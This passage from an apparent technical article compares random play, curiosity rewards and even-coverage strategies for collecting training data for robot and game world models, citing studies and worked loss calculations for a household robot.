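| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
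| Robot play, reordered | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

Models trained on six hours of robot play had only 2% lower error on successful attempts than models trained on six hours of demonstrations, but 18% lower error on missed grasps, which demonstrations rarely contain. The models trained on demonstrations often predicted a success that didn't happen. Training on five times as much play helped in every category except collisions.

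Yin and colleagues dealt with the repetitive data by reordering it. They sorted the play data into five ranks by its distance, in CLIP's encoding, from successful demonstrations. As training went on, they raised the share of the two most distant ranks from 10% to 50%.

The better predictions were useful in practice. Across 18 policies, success rates in the *PlayWorld* model correlated with real success rates at 0.88. Training a policy further inside the model improved its real success rate by up to 65%. The model trained on human play, in which people moved the objects freely, was the worst at predicting success rates. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt when it doesn't resemble what the policies do.

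The comparison with human data may favour robot play, because about 23% of the test clips came from π0.5, the kind of model that also collected the play. The results also don't show how much the researchers lost by giving up the uncertainty reward, because they didn't compare their method with a working uncertainty-driven robot. They propose giving priority to uncertain or rare interactions in future.

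### Random buttons and new screens

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combined random and novelty-seeking collection to train world models of old video games. From each starting point, a random agent pressed buttons for 10,000 steps, which was meant to cover the game's screens broadly. A second agent then trained for two rounds of 100,000 steps to reach screens that random play was unlikely to find. The researchers kept every step from both agents, so random play made up about 5% of the data.

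They call the second agent curious, but its reward doesn't depend on the world model's error. The program cuts each screen into 360 patches and turns every patch into two numbers with a fixed random formula. The reward is

r = 1 − max over i of sim(z, zᵢ),

where z is the encoding of the new screen, zᵢ are the encodings of earlier ones and sim is their cosine similarity. The memory resets after every episode, but in the second round it always includes the screens from the first. The agent therefore has to find something else.

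An agent that used the resulting world models to choose which buttons to press completed 3.4% fewer tasks on average than one without them, because the predictions were too inaccurate. Ashok and colleagues trained the models on both kinds of data together, so this result can't show which kind was more useful.

Other experiments do compare random collection with alternatives. According to *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, random actions gave the best data in Four Rooms, a small maze, when every run also started from a random position. A physical robot can't start from a random position unless someone carries it there. Random exploration became less effective in complex manipulation tasks where the starting positions were biased and the robot couldn't see everything. A better collection policy could help as much as collecting three times as much data. *WorldLLM*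 (2025) reports that in a text-based world, an agent rewarded for learning progress collected significantly better data than a random one, though not as good as an ideal reference collector's.

### Coverage of what?

A robot can spread its visits evenly only after someone decides which observations count as different. With raw pixels, a table of counts would treat nearly every frame as new, because even a 32 × 32 black-and-white image has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions.

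Rewarding a robot for pixel diversity doesn't avoid the noisy TV problem, even though the reward uses no perception loss. If a television shows static in which every pixel is black or white at random, any two frames have a mean squared difference of about 0.5. Two unrelated kitchen views with a pixel variance of 0.05 and the same average brightness differ by only about 0.1, so the robot would prefer the television.

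Counting positions and camera angles avoids the flicker but ignores everything that changes in the room. For a simulated four-legged robot with 29 state variables, Hazan and colleagues counted visits using its two position coordinates and five random combinations of the other variables. Dividing these seven numbers into bins still gave about 194 million cells, but each estimate of the visits used only 100,000 steps. The robot reached more distinct positions as the mixture of policies grew, but it can't have visited more than a tiny part of the grid.

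Some new observations also earn little reward under a fixed random encoding. In *GameBoyWorlds*, a new line of dialogue in a familiar box barely changes the screen. If it replaces 36 of the 360 patches and all patches count equally, the similarity stays around 0.9 and the reward is only about 0.1. Ashok and colleagues added a separate reward for new text in another experiment, but not when collecting data for the world models.

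Learned features can stay nearly the same when the image flickers or the kitchen's lighting changes. But if they come from the household robot's own perception model, they inherit its mistakes. After a month at the wall, the encoder may give all kitchen views nearly the same encoding, so one kitchen frame would seem to cover the whole room. The perception loss would also affect the robot's movements again, because it shapes the encoder that measures coverage. A frozen encoder trained elsewhere avoids that feedback, but it may not capture details that matter to the robot, such as whether a gripper is touching a cup.

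*LeCuration* (2026) uses a small world model's features to choose among recordings after collection. It repeatedly adds the recording farthest from those already chosen. This produces a varied set, but the paper has not yet tested whether training on it gives a better world model. A recording can also be far from the others because the camera was faulty.

### What even coverage costs

Equal quotas wasted a small share of visits in the four-place example, where only one place was a blank wall, but they waste a larger share on a finer map. Suppose the flat has 100 cells, of which 90 are blank and ten resemble the kitchen, each with a removable loss of 0.45. If every visit to a cell removes a tenth of its remaining removable loss, spreading 100 visits evenly reduces the removable loss in each kitchen-like cell to 0.405. Making ten visits to each of those cells instead reduces it to 0.157. Even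 coverage also keeps sending the robot to the street window after the model has learned everything it can about the traffic.

Each visit takes a physical robot time and battery charge, and causes wear. For each new policy, Hazan and colleagues used 150,000 simulated steps for training and 100,000 to estimate the visits. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need almost seven hours per policy, or about three and a half days for the twelve in the example.

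Some places are also dangerous to cover. The top of a staircase, for example, can appear on the map as a frontier. Safety limits reduce the risk but leave gaps in the data. For example, *PlayWorld*'s robot brings objects back before they leave its reach, so its data will contain few examples of a carrot falling off the table.

### Combining the two

Coverage rules work well when the robot's surroundings are small enough to list or contain a lot of noise, or when people need to know where the robot will be. They also suit the first weeks in a new home, when the model's estimates of its own error are least reliable. Curiosity is more useful when most of the space has little new to observe or when collecting and labelling each image is expensive.

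Drone surveys illustrate the difference. A drone photographs terrain, people label some of the images, and a model learns to name what each pixel shows. *An Informative Path Planning Framework for Active Learning in UAV-based Semantic Mapping* (2023) notes that simple coverage and random exploration easily find varied images when different types of terrain are close together. Of the simple methods tested, a fixed coverage pattern did best on one dataset and flying to random positions did best on two others.

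*Semi-Supervised Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation in Unknown Environments* (2023) combines coverage with uncertainty. Its planner ranks evenly spaced candidate positions along the frontiers by the model's uncertainty about the view from each one. The planner assigns unseen areas a fixed uncertainty value, which steers the drone toward them. In *Active Learning of Robot Vision Using Adaptive Path Planning* (2024), a planner that chose the most informative frontiers needed about 200 labelled images to match what a fixed coverage pattern achieved with 600.

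The combination does not always help. In *Informative Path Planning for Active Learning in Aerial Semantic Mapping* (2022), a frontier-based planner only matched the coverage pattern, while one that planned several steps ahead on a map of uncertainty did better than both. The drones also photographed static terrain, whereas a kitchen changes during data collection.

The household robot could split half its time equally among the four places, 12.5% each, and let a learning-progress reward allocate the other half. If the family uses all four places equally, no density ratio can exceed 2. With accurate progress estimates, the average loss after 96 visits would be between 0.237, the loss for a robot that always goes where it can learn most, and 0.246, the loss for equal visits. If the robot instead spent all of the reward-driven half at the window, the loss would be about 0.271, much lower than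 the 0.380 for a robot that always seeks the highest loss.

Even with the quotas, the self-collected loss isn't reliable. If a faulty reward sent the robot to the wall in its free half, the average loss over all its frames would drop from 0.455 to about 0.238 without any learning. The engineer should report the loss on the quota frames separately, scoring each frame before the model trains on it. If the times and camera directions for those frames were drawn at random, their average loss would stay at 0.455.
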